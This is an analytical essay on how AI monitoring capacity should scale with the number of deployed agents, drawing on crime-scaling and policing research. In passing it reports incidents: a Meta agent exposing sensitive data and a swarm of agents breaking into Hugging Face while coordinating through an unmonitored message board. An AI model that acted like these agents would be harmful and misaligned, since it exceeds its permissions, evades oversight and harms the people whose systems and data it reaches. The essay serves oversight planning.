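# How Much AI Oversight Is Needed as the Number of Deployed Agents Grows

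## The proportional rule and the choices that come before any calculation

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents that already write software, conduct business and handle people's everyday tasks. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). This was an incident, which means one harmful or forbidden act by one or more agents, whether or not anybody detects it. Companies use monitors to catch incidents. A monitor is an AI system or a person that checks what agents do and can raise an alert or stop them. A company's oversight capacity is all the checking work available to it,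 in computing power for AI monitors and in hours of human review.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents today and will run 10,000 next year. How much more oversight capacity should it buy? Growth on that scale is an ordinary planning assumption. *Agent Adoption* (2025), from the market research firm IDC, predicts that the world's 2,000 largest companies will increase their use of agents tenfold by 2027.

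The simplest answer is the proportional rule, which is that oversight capacity should grow at the same rate as the number of agents. If a company has one monitor for every 100 agents and grows from 1,000 agents to 10,000 next year, it would need to go from 10 monitors to 100.

### Who relies on the rule

The proportional rule is mostly an implicit assumption in product designs, budgets and rules of thumb. Hardly anyone argues that oversight should scale this way.

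Engineers come closest to making the proportional rule explicit. Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare several ways of placing monitors among agents that exchange messages. In the "sidecar" design, a separate monitor runs beside each agent and intercepts its messages, so ten times as many agents need ten times as many monitors. They also consider a gateway through which all messages must pass, whose load grows with traffic, and a listener that reads the whole shared conversation, which they describe as scaling independently. That description overstates its independence, because the listener has more to read when more agents are sending messages. In their own tests, inspection by a language model took several seconds per message on a laptop.

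People tend to think about human oversight in ratios. Microsoft's *AI at work* tells managers to find the optimal ratio of humans to agents for each task or project. A vendor's blog post, IXO's *The AI overseeing AI trap*, gives current practice as one human for ten agents, or one AI monitor for a hundred. IXO quotes these ratios to sell an alternative, so they show how people frame the problem but aren't evidence that the numbers are right. Such ratios also become awkward at scale. IDC expects more than a billion active agents worldwide by 2029, which would require over 100 million overseers at one human for ten agents. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, doubts that hiring would help, because he thinks no person or group of people can keep track of what more than perhaps ten agents are all doing. He concludes that governments should outlaw large swarms.

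A company that budgets monitoring as a fixed share of computing costs also follows the proportional rule, because its monitoring grows tenfold whenever its agents' computing does. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations and at first added more than 20% to the cost of running the model. But the percentage can change a lot. Anthropic cut the overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the expensive analysis for the small part that looked risky.

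Market forecasts express the ratio in money. In *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025), the research firm Gartner uses "guardian agents" to mean AI products that review, monitor or block what other AI systems do. To reach the predicted share, spending on guardian agents would have to grow much faster than spending on agents overall. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports that Gartner puts guardian agents at under 1% of companies' spending on agents today and expects 5 to 7% by 2028. If agent budgets grew tenfold while the share rose from 1% to 6%, spending on guardian agents would grow sixtyfold. Gartner therefore expects companies to catch up from a very low base, and the ratio could hold steady only after that. These are forecasts of what companies will buy, and they don't establish how much oversight companies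 need.

Some proposals have agents police one another. *AI agents and painted facades* argues that human review alone cannot scale to millions of agents and that auditing agents must share the work. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) considers having agents report on each other as an alternative to outside surveillance, but warns that this could lead to bullying where police and population are already adversaries. If every agent also monitors others, the number of monitors grows in proportion to the number of agents, even though no one decided that it should.

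*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, so they need monitoring too. At one monitor per 100 agents, this adds few monitors. A second layer needs one monitor per 10,000 agents, a third needs one per million, and all the layers together need about one per 99 agents. If every agent has its own sidecar monitor, the number of monitors grows without limit, because each monitor also needs its own.

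### Why a constant ratio is attractive

The best defence of the proportional rule is that it keeps the review time per agent constant. Suppose reviewers spend 50 hours a day on 1,000 agents, which is three minutes per agent. If the company expands to 10,000 agents and keeps the same 50 hours, each agent gets 18 seconds. With 500 hours, each gets three minutes again. As long as nothing else about an agent depends on how many others there are, its chance of causing an incident stays the same, and so does the chance that a monitor catches the incident. The planner needs no theory of misbehaviour and no data beyond the number of agents, which is useful when data are scarce.

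*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) offers a small test of how far the condition holds. It describes a system with one sidecar per agent, so the ratio stayed fixed as the number of agents rose from 4 to 64. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of violations it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct, fell from 0.95 to 0.92. Delay rose from 3.2 to 12.3 milliseconds, and the number of requests handled per second fell by about two-fifths. The paper attributes the lost accuracy to growing ambiguity about which entities the agents' messages referred to. The loss was slight and the fleet was small, but quality did fall while the ratio stayed constant.

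Interaction between agents is a bigger worry, because some incidents involve what agents do together, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. 1,000 agents form about 500,000 pairs, and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. If monitoring also grows tenfold, each pair gets a tenth of the attention it had before. *Norms at a Price* (2026) makes this point about agents that watch each other, arguing that mutual observation "thins combinatorially as populations scale". Not every pair will interact, so the number of pairs is an upper limit on the problem.

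The rule may require too much oversight, because some protective work needs doing only once. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence in which each agent has its own list of permitted functions but all agents share one central blocklist of known attacks. When engineers add an attack pattern to the blocklist, every agent gains the protection at once, however many there are. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) discusses potentially spending some $10–100 million to produce extremely good monitors for coding agents. Running the monitors would still cost more as agents do more, but the development cost would not rise with each new deployment.

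So a tenfold increase could be too little or too much, depending on which of these effects is larger. To say anything more definite, a planner needs two kinds of number.

### Scaling exponents and elasticities

A scaling exponent describes how a quantity grows with the size of a population. If incidents among N agents grow as N to the power b, then b is the exponent. When b is 1, growth is linear, and ten times the agents produce ten times the incidents. When b is 1.2, growth is superlinear, and ten times the agents produce about 16 times the incidents. When b is 0.8, growth is sublinear, and ten times the agents produce only about 6.3 times the incidents. Small differences in the exponent therefore matter a good deal when the number of agents grows a lot. Exponents can also describe delays and costs. In the sidecar test, 16 times as many agents came with 3.8 times the delay, an exponent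 of just under 0.5.

The proportional rule, in these terms, is the claim that oversight capacity should grow with an exponent of exactly 1.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the fleet's size is fixed and the elasticity of incidents with respect to oversight is −0.5, 1% more oversight brings about 0.5% fewer incidents, and 10% more brings nearly 5% fewer. If the elasticity stays at −0.5 throughout a tenfold increase in oversight, incidents are multiplied by 10 to the power −0.5, or about 0.32, so roughly a third of them remain. Multiplying the percentages doesn't work for such large changes, because a 900% rise in oversight would then imply an impossible 450% fall in incidents.

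The exponent measures how fast the problem grows, and the elasticity measures how much a little more oversight helps. Nobody has good estimates of either for large fleets of agents, though researchers have estimated exponents for crime in cities and elasticities for police.

### What to count

"Ten times as many agents" is imprecise because agents are hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, which could be counted as one agent or 18. For legal purposes, they would draw the boundaries around shared goals, so copies pursuing the same end could count as a single agent. The choice also matters for planning. If a company sets oversight by the number of agents, a software update that splits one agent's job among 18 copies raises the oversight requirement eighteenfold,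 and an update that merges them lowers it again, even if the work has not changed.

Work per agent can also change. IDC predicts that agent use will increase tenfold by 2027 and that tokens and API calls will increase a thousandfold, which means a hundred times more activity per agent. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and API calls are requests from one piece of software to another.) The exact figure deserves little weight, because it is a forecast and IDC combines tokens and calls. But two planners could both follow the proportional rule and reach very different results, since one who counted agents would increase oversight tenfold and one who counted tokens would increase it a thousandfold.

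Counting actions is a compromise between the two. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that humans could eventually understand most individual actions of an AI system if they spent long enough on each, but that the cost of doing this for a great many actions is the practical limit. Developers must therefore set an oversight budget per action. Keeping that budget fixed gives the proportional rule, with actions as the unit. However, this ignores differences in what actions can damage. Srikumar and Nguyen report that, among the tools agents use, the share that directly edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The average action in 2026 may well deserve closer review than the average one in 2024.

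Tokens matter most for cost because an AI monitor has to read the text. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. The analysis cost roughly $400,000 in AI usage, or about $300 per transcript if the board's files are included. Analyzing the same number of short transcripts would have cost far less.

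Based on these cases, my rule of thumb is that tokens are the sensible unit for sizing AI monitors and consequential actions are the better unit for human review.

The number of agents still matters where agents interact. A planner who knows only the number of agents can rely on it if the work per agent is steady. Otherwise, the planner has to multiply the growth in agents by the growth in work per agent.

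### What to hold constant

Even with an agreed unit, "enough" oversight depends on the goal, and there are at least three reasonable ones.

A company might aim to hold the incident rate constant, meaning incidents per agent over a fixed period. People usually compare the safety of cities of different sizes this way, and it suits a company asking whether its agents are as reliable as they were last year. It is also the goal the proportional rule serves best, because if equal attention per agent produces equal behaviour, ten times the oversight for ten times the agents keeps the rate constant.

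People harmed by incidents, such as customers whose data leaked, may care more about the total number of incidents than the rate per agent. If a fleet of 1,000 agents causes 20 incidents a year, a fleet ten times larger will cause 200 at the same rate. To keep the total at 20, each agent must become one-tenth as likely to cause an incident. Keeping oversight per agent constant won't achieve this unless the monitors or the agents improve. Otherwise, oversight must grow faster than the fleet.

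For some harms even one incident is too many, so the goal is to keep the chance of any occurring low. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With 1,000 agents, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1%. With 10,000 it is about 1%, and with a million it is about 63%. To hold that chance steady, the risk per agent must fall roughly as fast as the fleet grows, much as it must to hold the total steady. But the monitoring may be quite different, because catastrophes are too rare for a planner to watch the rate and adjust, and extra checks that catch many small errors might do nothing to prevent the worst ones. Similarly, Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes deployments, because an agent that summarises meeting notes does not need the same scrutiny as one that runs compliance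 checks on loans.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. *Norms at a Price* notes that in the Hugging Face case, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board that nobody was monitoring. Adding up the agents' separate risks would have missed the danger of their acting together.

A company can set a different goal for each kind of failure. It might tolerate ten times as many badly formatted spreadsheets from ten times as many agents, allow no increase in data leaks, and set a fixed limit on the yearly chance that an agent disables a hospital's systems. Each goal requires oversight to grow at its own rate.

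## Estimating how misbehaviour grows with numbers, from crime in cities

Researchers have many estimates of how crime grows with a city's population, because police count crimes and censuses count residents. A city is an imperfect model of a fleet of AI agents, but it is a large population whose members mostly act alone, sometimes act together and occasionally break the rules, while a limited number of officers watch them.

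### Serious crime across US cities

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, produced the best-known estimate. For serious crime they used 2003 figures from 287 US metropolitan areas. A metropolitan area is a central city plus the surrounding places from which many residents commute to it, so it comes closer to a single labour market than to a city in the legal sense. They assumed that crime follows a power law:

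crime = a × N^b

Here N is the population, a is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives log(crime) = log(a) + b × log(N), so b is the slope of the straight line that best fits the cities' data. The slope was 1.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.18.

A city with twice the population therefore has about 2.23 (2^1.16) times as much crime, or 12% more per head. A city ten times larger has about 14.5 times as much crime, or 1.45 times as much per head (confidence interval 1.29 to 1.51). If incidents among agents grew in the same way, a company whose 1,000 agents caused 20 incidents a year could expect about 290 a year from 10,000 agents, compared with 200 if the rate per agent stayed constant.

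Population accounted for 89% of the variation in total crime (both in logarithms), but much of that fit is trivial, since New York will have more crimes than a small town under almost any theory. The same figures imply that population explains only about 13% of the variation in crime per head, because dividing by population lowers the slope from 1.16 to 0.16 but leaves the scatter around the line unchanged. Cities of equal size can have very different crime rates. Similarly, if a company applied the exponent to its own fleet of agents, the actual amount of misbehaviour could be far from the prediction.

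Bettencourt and colleagues estimated exponents for many other quantities and found that they fell into three groups. Infrastructure such as petrol stations and electrical cable had exponents around 0.8, because people in larger cities share it more efficiently. Household needs such as housing had exponents close to 1. Wages, patents, new AIDS cases and crime had exponents between 1.1 and 1.3. The researchers concluded that this last group grows faster than population because people have more contact with each other in larger cities. That is a reasonable guess, but similar exponents are weak evidence that these quantities have the same cause.

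### Why larger cities have more crime per head

Economists had found a similar figure earlier. Chang, Kim and Jeon (2019), in *Do Larger Cities Experience Lower Crime Rates?*, report that Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote estimated the elasticity of serious crime per head with respect to city population at 0.16 for 1982 and 0.28 for 1970. Since crime per head is total crime divided by N, adding 1 converts these elasticities into exponents of 1.16 and 1.28. (Chang and colleagues convert the first to 1.125, which appears to be a slip.)

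The figures for 1982 and 2003 match, which is encouraging, but the 1970 figure was higher, so 1.16 can't be assumed to be constant. A city ten times larger than another had 1.9 times the crime per head in 1970, but 1.45 times in 1982. Something other than the number of residents must have changed between those years.

Glaeser and Sacerdote (1996), in *Why Is There More Crime in Cities?*, tried to divide the excess crime in cities among its causes. They combined surveys of crime victims, a long-running survey that asked young Americans about their own offending, and police records collected by the FBI. Larger financial gains from crime explained about 27% of the difference between large and small places, though much less for crimes such as rape and assault, where money is rarely the motive. The published version, Glaeser and Sacerdote (1999), gives this share as no more than a quarter. Offenders'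 lower chances of being arrested and of being recognised together explained at most 20%. The remaining 45 to 60% was associated with observable characteristics of the residents and the cities, especially family structure, tastes and social influences. Glaeser and Sacerdote could not explain why those characteristics are associated with urban living.

The share due to arrest and recognition matters most here, because it means the exponent describes places where enforcement gets weaker as population rises. Using the exponent to predict incidents under equally strong enforcement would overstate them slightly. Taking a fifth off the excess of 0.16 leaves an exponent of about 1.13, and a city ten times larger would still have 1.34 times the crime per head.

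The largest share is harder to apply to agents. A thousand copies of one model have no family structure, and adding copies does not change the mix of characters in a company's fleet the way growth changes the mix of people in a city.

### Crimes that need partners

A single exponent for serious crime also hides large differences between offences. *Modeling the origin of urban-output scaling laws* (Yang, Papachristos and Abrams, 2019) separates the seven types of crime the FBI tracks. The table gives their exponents for US metropolitan areas in 2002, the crime per head that each exponent implies for a city ten times larger, and the average number of recorded offenders per crime in two sets of police data.

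| Crime | Exponent (95% interval) | Crime per head in a tenfold larger city | Offenders per crime, national data | Offenders per crime, Chicago arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larceny (theft without force or break-in) | 0.98 (0.95–1.02) | 0.95 times | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Rape | 0.98 (0.92–1.04) | 0.95 times | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Burglary | 1.01 (0.96–1.05) | 1.02 times | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| Aggravated assault | 1.13 (1.06–1.20) | 1.35 times | 1.33 | 1.12 |
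| Murder | 1.22 (1.14–1.30) | 1.66 times | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 1.32 (1.27–1.38) | 2.09 times | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| Robbery | 1.38 (1.31–1.45) | 2.40 times | 1.74 | 1.41 |

A city ten times larger has about 24 times as many robberies but only 9.5 times as many rapes. The exponent for total crime therefore depends on which crimes are counted. Larcenies far outnumber robberies, so a total that counted every offence equally would have an exponent closer to 1 than the exponents for violent crime.

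Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of partners an offence requires. In their model, a crime happens when a would-be offender finds everyone needed to commit it. Total crime is then proportional to the population N times the chance that a person finds n suitable partners among the u different people they meet.

Suppose each acquaintance has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a suitable partner. Somebody who meets 50 people has about a 5% chance of finding one, and somebody who meets 100 has about a 10% chance, so doubling the acquaintances roughly doubles the chance. If the crime needs two partners, the offender has to succeed twice, and doubling the acquaintances roughly quadruples the chance. For somebody with u acquaintances who needs n partners, the chance is roughly proportional to u^n, so total crime in a city of N people is roughly proportional to N × u^n.

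The last step is to specify how u depends on the size of the city. Yang and colleagues assume that everyone has the same number of encounters wherever they live, but that people in large cities meet somebody new more often than people in small towns, who keep meeting the same people. If the number of different people met grows as N^k, total crime grows with an exponent of 1 + n × k, so crimes that need no partner grow linearly and each partner required adds k to the exponent.

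The national data record an average of 1.74 offenders per robbery and 1.29 per rape, so n is 0.74 for robbery and 0.29 for rape. These are fractions because n is an average and most of the crimes have one recorded offender. If k is two-thirds, a value chosen for illustration, the exponents would be 1.49 for robbery and 1.19 for rape, both higher than the measured 1.38 and 0.98. Yang and colleagues also subtract 0.12 from every exponent, arguing that higher wages in large cities make crime less tempting. This gives 1.37 for robbery, very close to the measured value, and 1.07 for rape, still a little too high. With this correction, a crime that never needed a partner would have an exponent of 0.88 and become rarer per head as cities grew.

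The evidence for the idea is decent. Across the seven crimes, the correlation between the average number of offenders and how far the exponent exceeded 1 was 0.76 in both the national data and the Chicago arrests. One parameter in the model describes how quickly contact falls off from a person's closest associates to more distant ones. Its fitted value was 0.93 for the national data and 0.69 for the Chicago data. When the researchers measured this quantity in the emails of employees at Enron, the failed energy company, the average was also 0.69. The model fit patents well too, with the number of inventors in place of the number of offenders.

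However, seven crimes are a small sample. The researchers fitted 98 sets of figures, but these cover the same seven crimes over 14 years, and the exponents barely changed from year to year. Burglary fits the pattern poorly, because it involves more offenders on average than aggravated assault in both sets of police data, yet it grows linearly and assault does not. The offender counts are also poor, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because police often identify or arrest only one member of a group.

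Other research casts doubt on the mechanism. If large cities make partners easier to find, a larger share of their crimes should be joint ones. *City Size and Crime* (Goff, 2025) describes a 2010 study by Stewart D'Alessio and Lisa Stolzenberg that checked this in US police records and found that the share of joint offending was either lower in larger cities or unrelated to their size. They took this as evidence, though not decisive, that cities weaken the informal control neighbours have over one another. *Crime and Social Interactions*, by Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, builds an index of how much people's decisions to offend influence each other. It was highest for larceny and car theft, moderate for robbery, and close to zero for murder and rape. Rape fits the collaboration model, but larceny and murder show the opposite of the pattern it predicts. The index measures influence in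 general, including imitation, so it doesn't directly contradict a model about needing partners, but it does suggest that the "social" crimes are not the same as the superlinear ones.

The difference between robbery and rape is therefore much better established than the reason for it. If partners are the reason, the exponent should be near 1 for incidents that one agent can cause alone, such as deleting the wrong files, and higher for incidents that take several agents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

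### How well the exponent holds up

The collaboration model also implies that superlinear growth should fade in very large cities. People have time for only so many encounters, and once nearly all of these are with strangers, a larger population makes little difference. Chang and colleagues found such a pattern in up to 758 US cities between 1999 and 2014. The exponent for violent crime was 1.42 across all cities, 1.18 among the 100 largest and 0.94 among the 50 largest. In the 2014 figures they cite, cities of 500,000 to a million people had 874 violent crimes per 100,000 residents and cities of over a million had 659. Goff describes an earlier study by James Nolan in which property crime per head also fell with size among cities of more than 250,000 people.

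Saturated social contacts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among the 12 largest cities the exponent was 1.29 in 1999, 0.98 in 2007 and 1.17 in 2014, and residents' social lives can't have changed that much in 15 years. Policing, drug markets and the age of the population might have, and with only 12 cities, a change in one or two of them can shift the estimated exponent. The result still matters for extrapolation, because an exponent that mostly reflects small and medium-sized cities may be too high for the largest ones, and a company planning for far more agents than it has ever run would be relying on that part of the curve.

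Evidence from other countries supports the split between types of crime more strongly than it supports any single exponent. Oliveira (2020), in *More crime in cities?*, studied theft and burglary in 12 countries. Theft grew superlinearly in nine of the 11 countries with data, with exponents from 1.10 to 1.67. For burglary, he could not reject linear growth in seven of ten countries. Burglary was superlinear in France and the United Kingdom and sublinear in Canada. The theft exponents vary so widely that 1.16 looks like only one value among many. At an exponent of 1.67, a city ten times larger would have 4.7 times the thefts per head.

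#### Commuters

Some of the excess might come from counting the wrong people. Crime figures include offences by and against visitors, while the population figure usually covers only residents. Puttock, Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Larger cities, more commuters, more crime?*, examined this in 320 areas of England and Wales, using police records from 2011–12 and the 2011 census. With population alone in the model, the exponent was 1.22 for theft and 1.25 for burglary. They then added the number of people who commute into each area:

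crime = a × (residents)^c × (commuters)^d

For theft, c fell to 0.92 and d was 0.32. For burglary, c was 1.06 and d was 0.20. Both confidence intervals for c include 1, so with the number of commuters fixed, both crimes grew roughly in proportion to the number of residents.

The figures from Puttock and colleagues suggest that larger cities would still have disproportionately more crime if their official populations included commuters. The number of incoming commuters grows roughly in proportion to the number of residents, so including them would enlarge every city by a similar factor on average and barely change the slope. The excess disappears only when comparing places with different numbers of residents but the same number of commuters, and large cities seldom have as few commuters as small ones. If an area's residents and commuters both double, the model predicts about 2.4 times as much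 theft and burglary.

The study shows that among areas of equal population, those that draw in more outsiders have more theft. Leeds had about 121,000 incoming commuters for 751,000 residents. If a company opens its systems to other firms' agents, those agents are like commuters, and a count of the agents the company itself deploys would leave them out.

#### Boundaries and fitting

The choice of city boundary can also change the result. Yang and colleagues found linear growth for larceny across US metropolitan areas, while Oliveira found superlinear growth for theft across 8,337 US places. The analyses also used different fitting methods, but the difference in units is a likely reason, because data for a metropolitan area average a busy centre with its quiet suburbs, while data for separate towns do not combine them. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*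 (2019) lists this sensitivity to boundaries among the main criticisms of urban scaling, along with the influence of economic conditions and public policy on the exponents.

Some researchers use density to avoid having to define city limits. Hanley, Lewis and Ribeiro (2016), in *Rural to Urban Population Density Scaling of Crime and Property Transactions*, compared crimes per hectare with people per hectare in the parliamentary constituencies of England and Wales. Their exponent for all crime was 1.16, the same as the American figure, but it describes growth with density rather than with total population. For several crimes, the exponent changed above a certain density. It rose from 1.55 to 2.12 for robbery and fell from 1.26 to 0.63 for shoplifting. The rise for robbery is evidence against the idea that superlinear growth always fades as places get more crowded.

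The usual way of fitting the line, a regression on logarithms, gives a small town as much weight as Los Angeles and cannot include a town with no crimes, because zero has no logarithm. Yang and colleagues report that when Jorge Leitão and others re-examined a variety of scaling data with more careful statistical models, the models often did not fit the data and many exponents were indistinguishable from 1. Oliveira used Leitão's approach, which makes his results more trustworthy on this point. Even so, of the nine countries where he found that theft rose faster than population, a power law described the data adequately in only five. In the other four, no single exponent described the increase.

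The narrow interval around 1.16 therefore understates the uncertainty. It covers only sampling error, assuming that the power law and the city boundaries are right. Changing the type of crime, the country, the decade or the boundaries has moved the estimate by several times the interval's width.

### From many cities to one growing city

All these exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time. A company that expands from 1,000 agents to 10,000 is like a single city growing, and researchers disagree about whether these exponents predict how crime changes as one city grows.

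The exponent measured across cities in a single year can differ greatly from the one measured over a single city's history. Suppose the exponent of 1.16 holds exactly across cities in every year, and one city grows by 10% over a decade. Its crime should rise by about 12%. But suppose crime also falls by 20% nationwide over that decade, for reasons unrelated to city size. The city's crime then falls by 11% overall, and an exponent computed from its history alone would be about −1.2. If the city had grown tenfold instead, the same nationwide fall would lower the exponent only slightly, to 1.06.

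Depersin and Barthelemy (2018), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, studied traffic congestion over time and, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, argued that quantities like this depend on how a city grew as well as on its present size. Two cities of a million people may then have different levels of congestion because one grew faster. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* takes the same position, as its title shows.

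Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2019) offer a partial defence in *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities*. They followed 5,507 Brazilian municipalities and found that each had its own exponent over time, but that the average of these came close to the exponent across cities once they removed outside influences and kept only the cities that had grown enough. As the example above suggests, both conditions help because a nationwide trend can swamp the effect of growth in a city that barely grows. However, their data cover economic output and the length of water pipes, and crime may not behave like either. The question remains open, and work on it continues in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (2026).

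Comparing cities may also overstate how much crime rises as a city grows. Glaeser and Sacerdote traced about half of the excess crime in large cities to characteristics of the residents and the cities, and some of those characteristics may have existed before the population grew. For example, a port might attract both settlers and smugglers. Adding people to an inland town would not make it a port, so its crime would grow more slowly than the comparison implies.

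The effect of numbers is easier to distinguish from background variation in fleets of agents than in cities, because a fleet can grow tenfold in a year or two. However, the company will probably replace the underlying model during that period, and a new model can shift every agent's incident rate at once, making the effect of numbers harder to isolate.

### Growth with the number of police held fixed

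*Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (McCrary, 2019) uses yearly changes within cities to estimate how much crime rises when a city's population rises. McCrary calls this the population elasticity of crime. If the elasticity is 1, crime per head stays the same as the city grows.

Earlier studies of police and crime included such elasticities without drawing attention to them, and the values were very low. Taken at face value, they implied that crime per head falls steeply as cities grow. McCrary attributes the low values to bad population data. Official figures are fairly reliable for telling a city of 200,000 people from one of 400,000, but poor for telling whether a city grew by 1% or 2% last year. When the recorded yearly changes are mostly noise, a regression finds little connection between them and crime, even if the true connection is strong. McCrary uses two separate measures of population,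 whose errors should be unrelated, and corrects one with the other. After the correction, crime rises "nearly one-for-one" with population, even in the short run.

McCrary describes this work in progress in a two-page seminar memo and gives neither the estimate nor an interval. The work is still closely relevant to oversight if we know how policing changed as the population grew.

McCrary doesn't say whether his elasticity holds the number of police fixed. His informal version of the question, how much more crime to expect if a city doubled in size, would fit either reading. But he says he is applying the approach of his 2018 paper with Aaron Chalfin, *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, which relates the growth of crime to the growth of both the police force and the population in the same equation. In a regression of that kind, the coefficient on population measures how crime changes when population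 grows and police numbers do not. So the elasticity near 1 very probably holds the number of police fixed, which means that each officer has more residents to cover as the city grows. The equation also controls for changes common to all cities in a given year, such as the nationwide trends in the earlier example.

Bettencourt and colleagues' 1.16 does not hold police fixed. It compares cities with whatever forces they happen to have. To see how the two figures relate, suppose police numbers grow as N^p, and 1% more police reduces crime by e%. If crime would grow as N^c with the number of police fixed, the exponent that a comparison across cities finds is:

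b = c − e × p

If e is 0.5, a value chosen purely for illustration, and police grow in proportion to population, so that p is 1, then McCrary's c of about 1 gives a b of 0.5. A city that doubled both its residents and its police would have only 1.4 times the crime, and crime per head would fall by about 30%. A b of 1.16 would instead imply a c of 1.66. With the number of police unchanged, a tenfold increase in population would multiply crime by 10 if c is 1 and by about 46 if c is 1.66.

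So the two estimates differ by much more than the gap between 1 and 1.16, at least if larger cities have roughly proportional police forces. Part of the difference may arise because McCrary measures what happens within a year or so, before newcomers have had much chance to find partners or lose their inhibitions, while the differences between cities built up over generations. The characteristics that Glaeser and Sacerdote identified could explain more of it, since they raise crime in large cities but are not an effect of adding people.

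McCrary's elasticity is the closer match to a company that adds agents without changing its monitors, because it measures how crime changes as the same population grows and enforcement stays fixed. But it rests on an unfinished paper with no published number. The 1.16 figure is far better documented, but it measures how crime differs between large and small populations after each has settled on its own level of policing.

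## Estimating what an extra monitor prevents, from studies of police

How fast crime grows in a city that also hires police depends on e, the percentage by which crime falls when police numbers rise by 1%. Researchers have published estimates of e since 1971, mostly for American cities. They usually write it as an elasticity with a minus sign, so an e of 0.5 appears as −0.5. A positive elasticity means crime rises when police numbers do.

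### Why places with more police have more crime

The simplest way to estimate the elasticity is to compare places that have many police with places that have few, but this gives absurd answers. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) made this comparison across the police forces of England and Wales for 2005–06 and got an elasticity of +0.81, meaning that areas with 10% more police had about 8% more crime.

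The likely reason is reverse causality, meaning that crime leads places to hire police. Suppose one town has 100 crimes a year. Another would have 300 with the same number of officers, so it hires twice as many, which reduces the number to 200. The second town then has twice the police and twice the crime, even though the extra officers prevented a third of the crime it would have had. Similarly, a company that assigns most of its monitors to its riskiest agents would record the most incidents among the agents it watches most closely.

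Comparing each city with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences between cities. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a city may hire officers when crime is rising. Researchers have therefore looked for occasions when police numbers changed for reasons unrelated to crime.

### Elections and a weighting error

In *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (1997), Steven Levitt showed that 59 large US cities hired police faster in years when a mayor or governor faced election. Because crime doesn't affect election dates, he used instrumental variables to isolate the part of each city's hiring that elections predicted, then checked whether crime fell afterwards.

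His estimated elasticity for violent crime as a whole was −1.39, with a standard error of 0.55. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate. At that elasticity, 10% more police would cut violent crime by about 12%. For property crime he got −0.38 with a standard error of 0.83, so the true elasticity could easily be zero. He concluded that police substantially reduce violent crime but have a smaller effect on property crime.

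In 2002, McCrary reran the analysis with Levitt's data and computer program and found a weighting error. Levitt had combined several types of crime in one estimate, and the program gave more weight to crimes whose numbers varied more from year to year, when it should have given them less weight. Murders, for example, are rare, and their growth rate has a standard deviation of 26%, compared with 10% for larceny.

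Correcting the weights barely changed the elasticity for murder, from −3.05 to −3.03, but more than doubled its standard error, from 0.91 to 2.03. The estimate for all violent crime, which had depended heavily on murder, shrank to −0.79, with a standard error of 0.61 and a confidence interval from −2.0 to 0.4. The estimate for property crime became 0.00, with a standard error of 0.34.

The corrected figures support neither of Levitt's conclusions. They don't show that police are useless either, since the new interval still includes the original −1.39. Elections explain only about 2% of the variation in how fast police forces grow, which is too little to determine whether police reduce crime. McCrary collected more accurate election dates to see if they would help, and got −0.66 with a standard error of 0.65.

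Levitt replied with another instrument, the number of firefighters, reasoning that a city with money to spend hires both police and firefighters. This gave estimates of −0.44 for violent crime and −0.50 for property crime, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.24. These estimates are more precise, but they depend on the assumption that whatever leads a city to hire firefighters has no separate effect on crime. A booming local economy could well have such an effect.

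### Two counts of the same officers

Chalfin and McCrary (2018) argue in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* that researchers had worried too much about reverse causality and too little about errors in police data. According to the FBI's figures, New York had 37,240 officers in 2002, 28,614 in 2003 and 35,513 in 2004. The city's internal records put the 2003 number at 36,700, so most of the drop that year in the FBI's figures was an error.

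Smaller errors are common. Some forms require the number of officers on a particular date, and that number changes during the year. Whoever fills in the form may include civilian staff or recruits still at the police academy, or report the number of officers the city has authorised when many of those posts are vacant.

As with McCrary's population figures, these errors hardly matter when comparing cities but can swamp the real changes from one year to the next.

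They push the estimated elasticity towards zero, because crime doesn't respond to a clerical mistake. If the errors are random, then:

estimated elasticity = true elasticity × V / (V + E)

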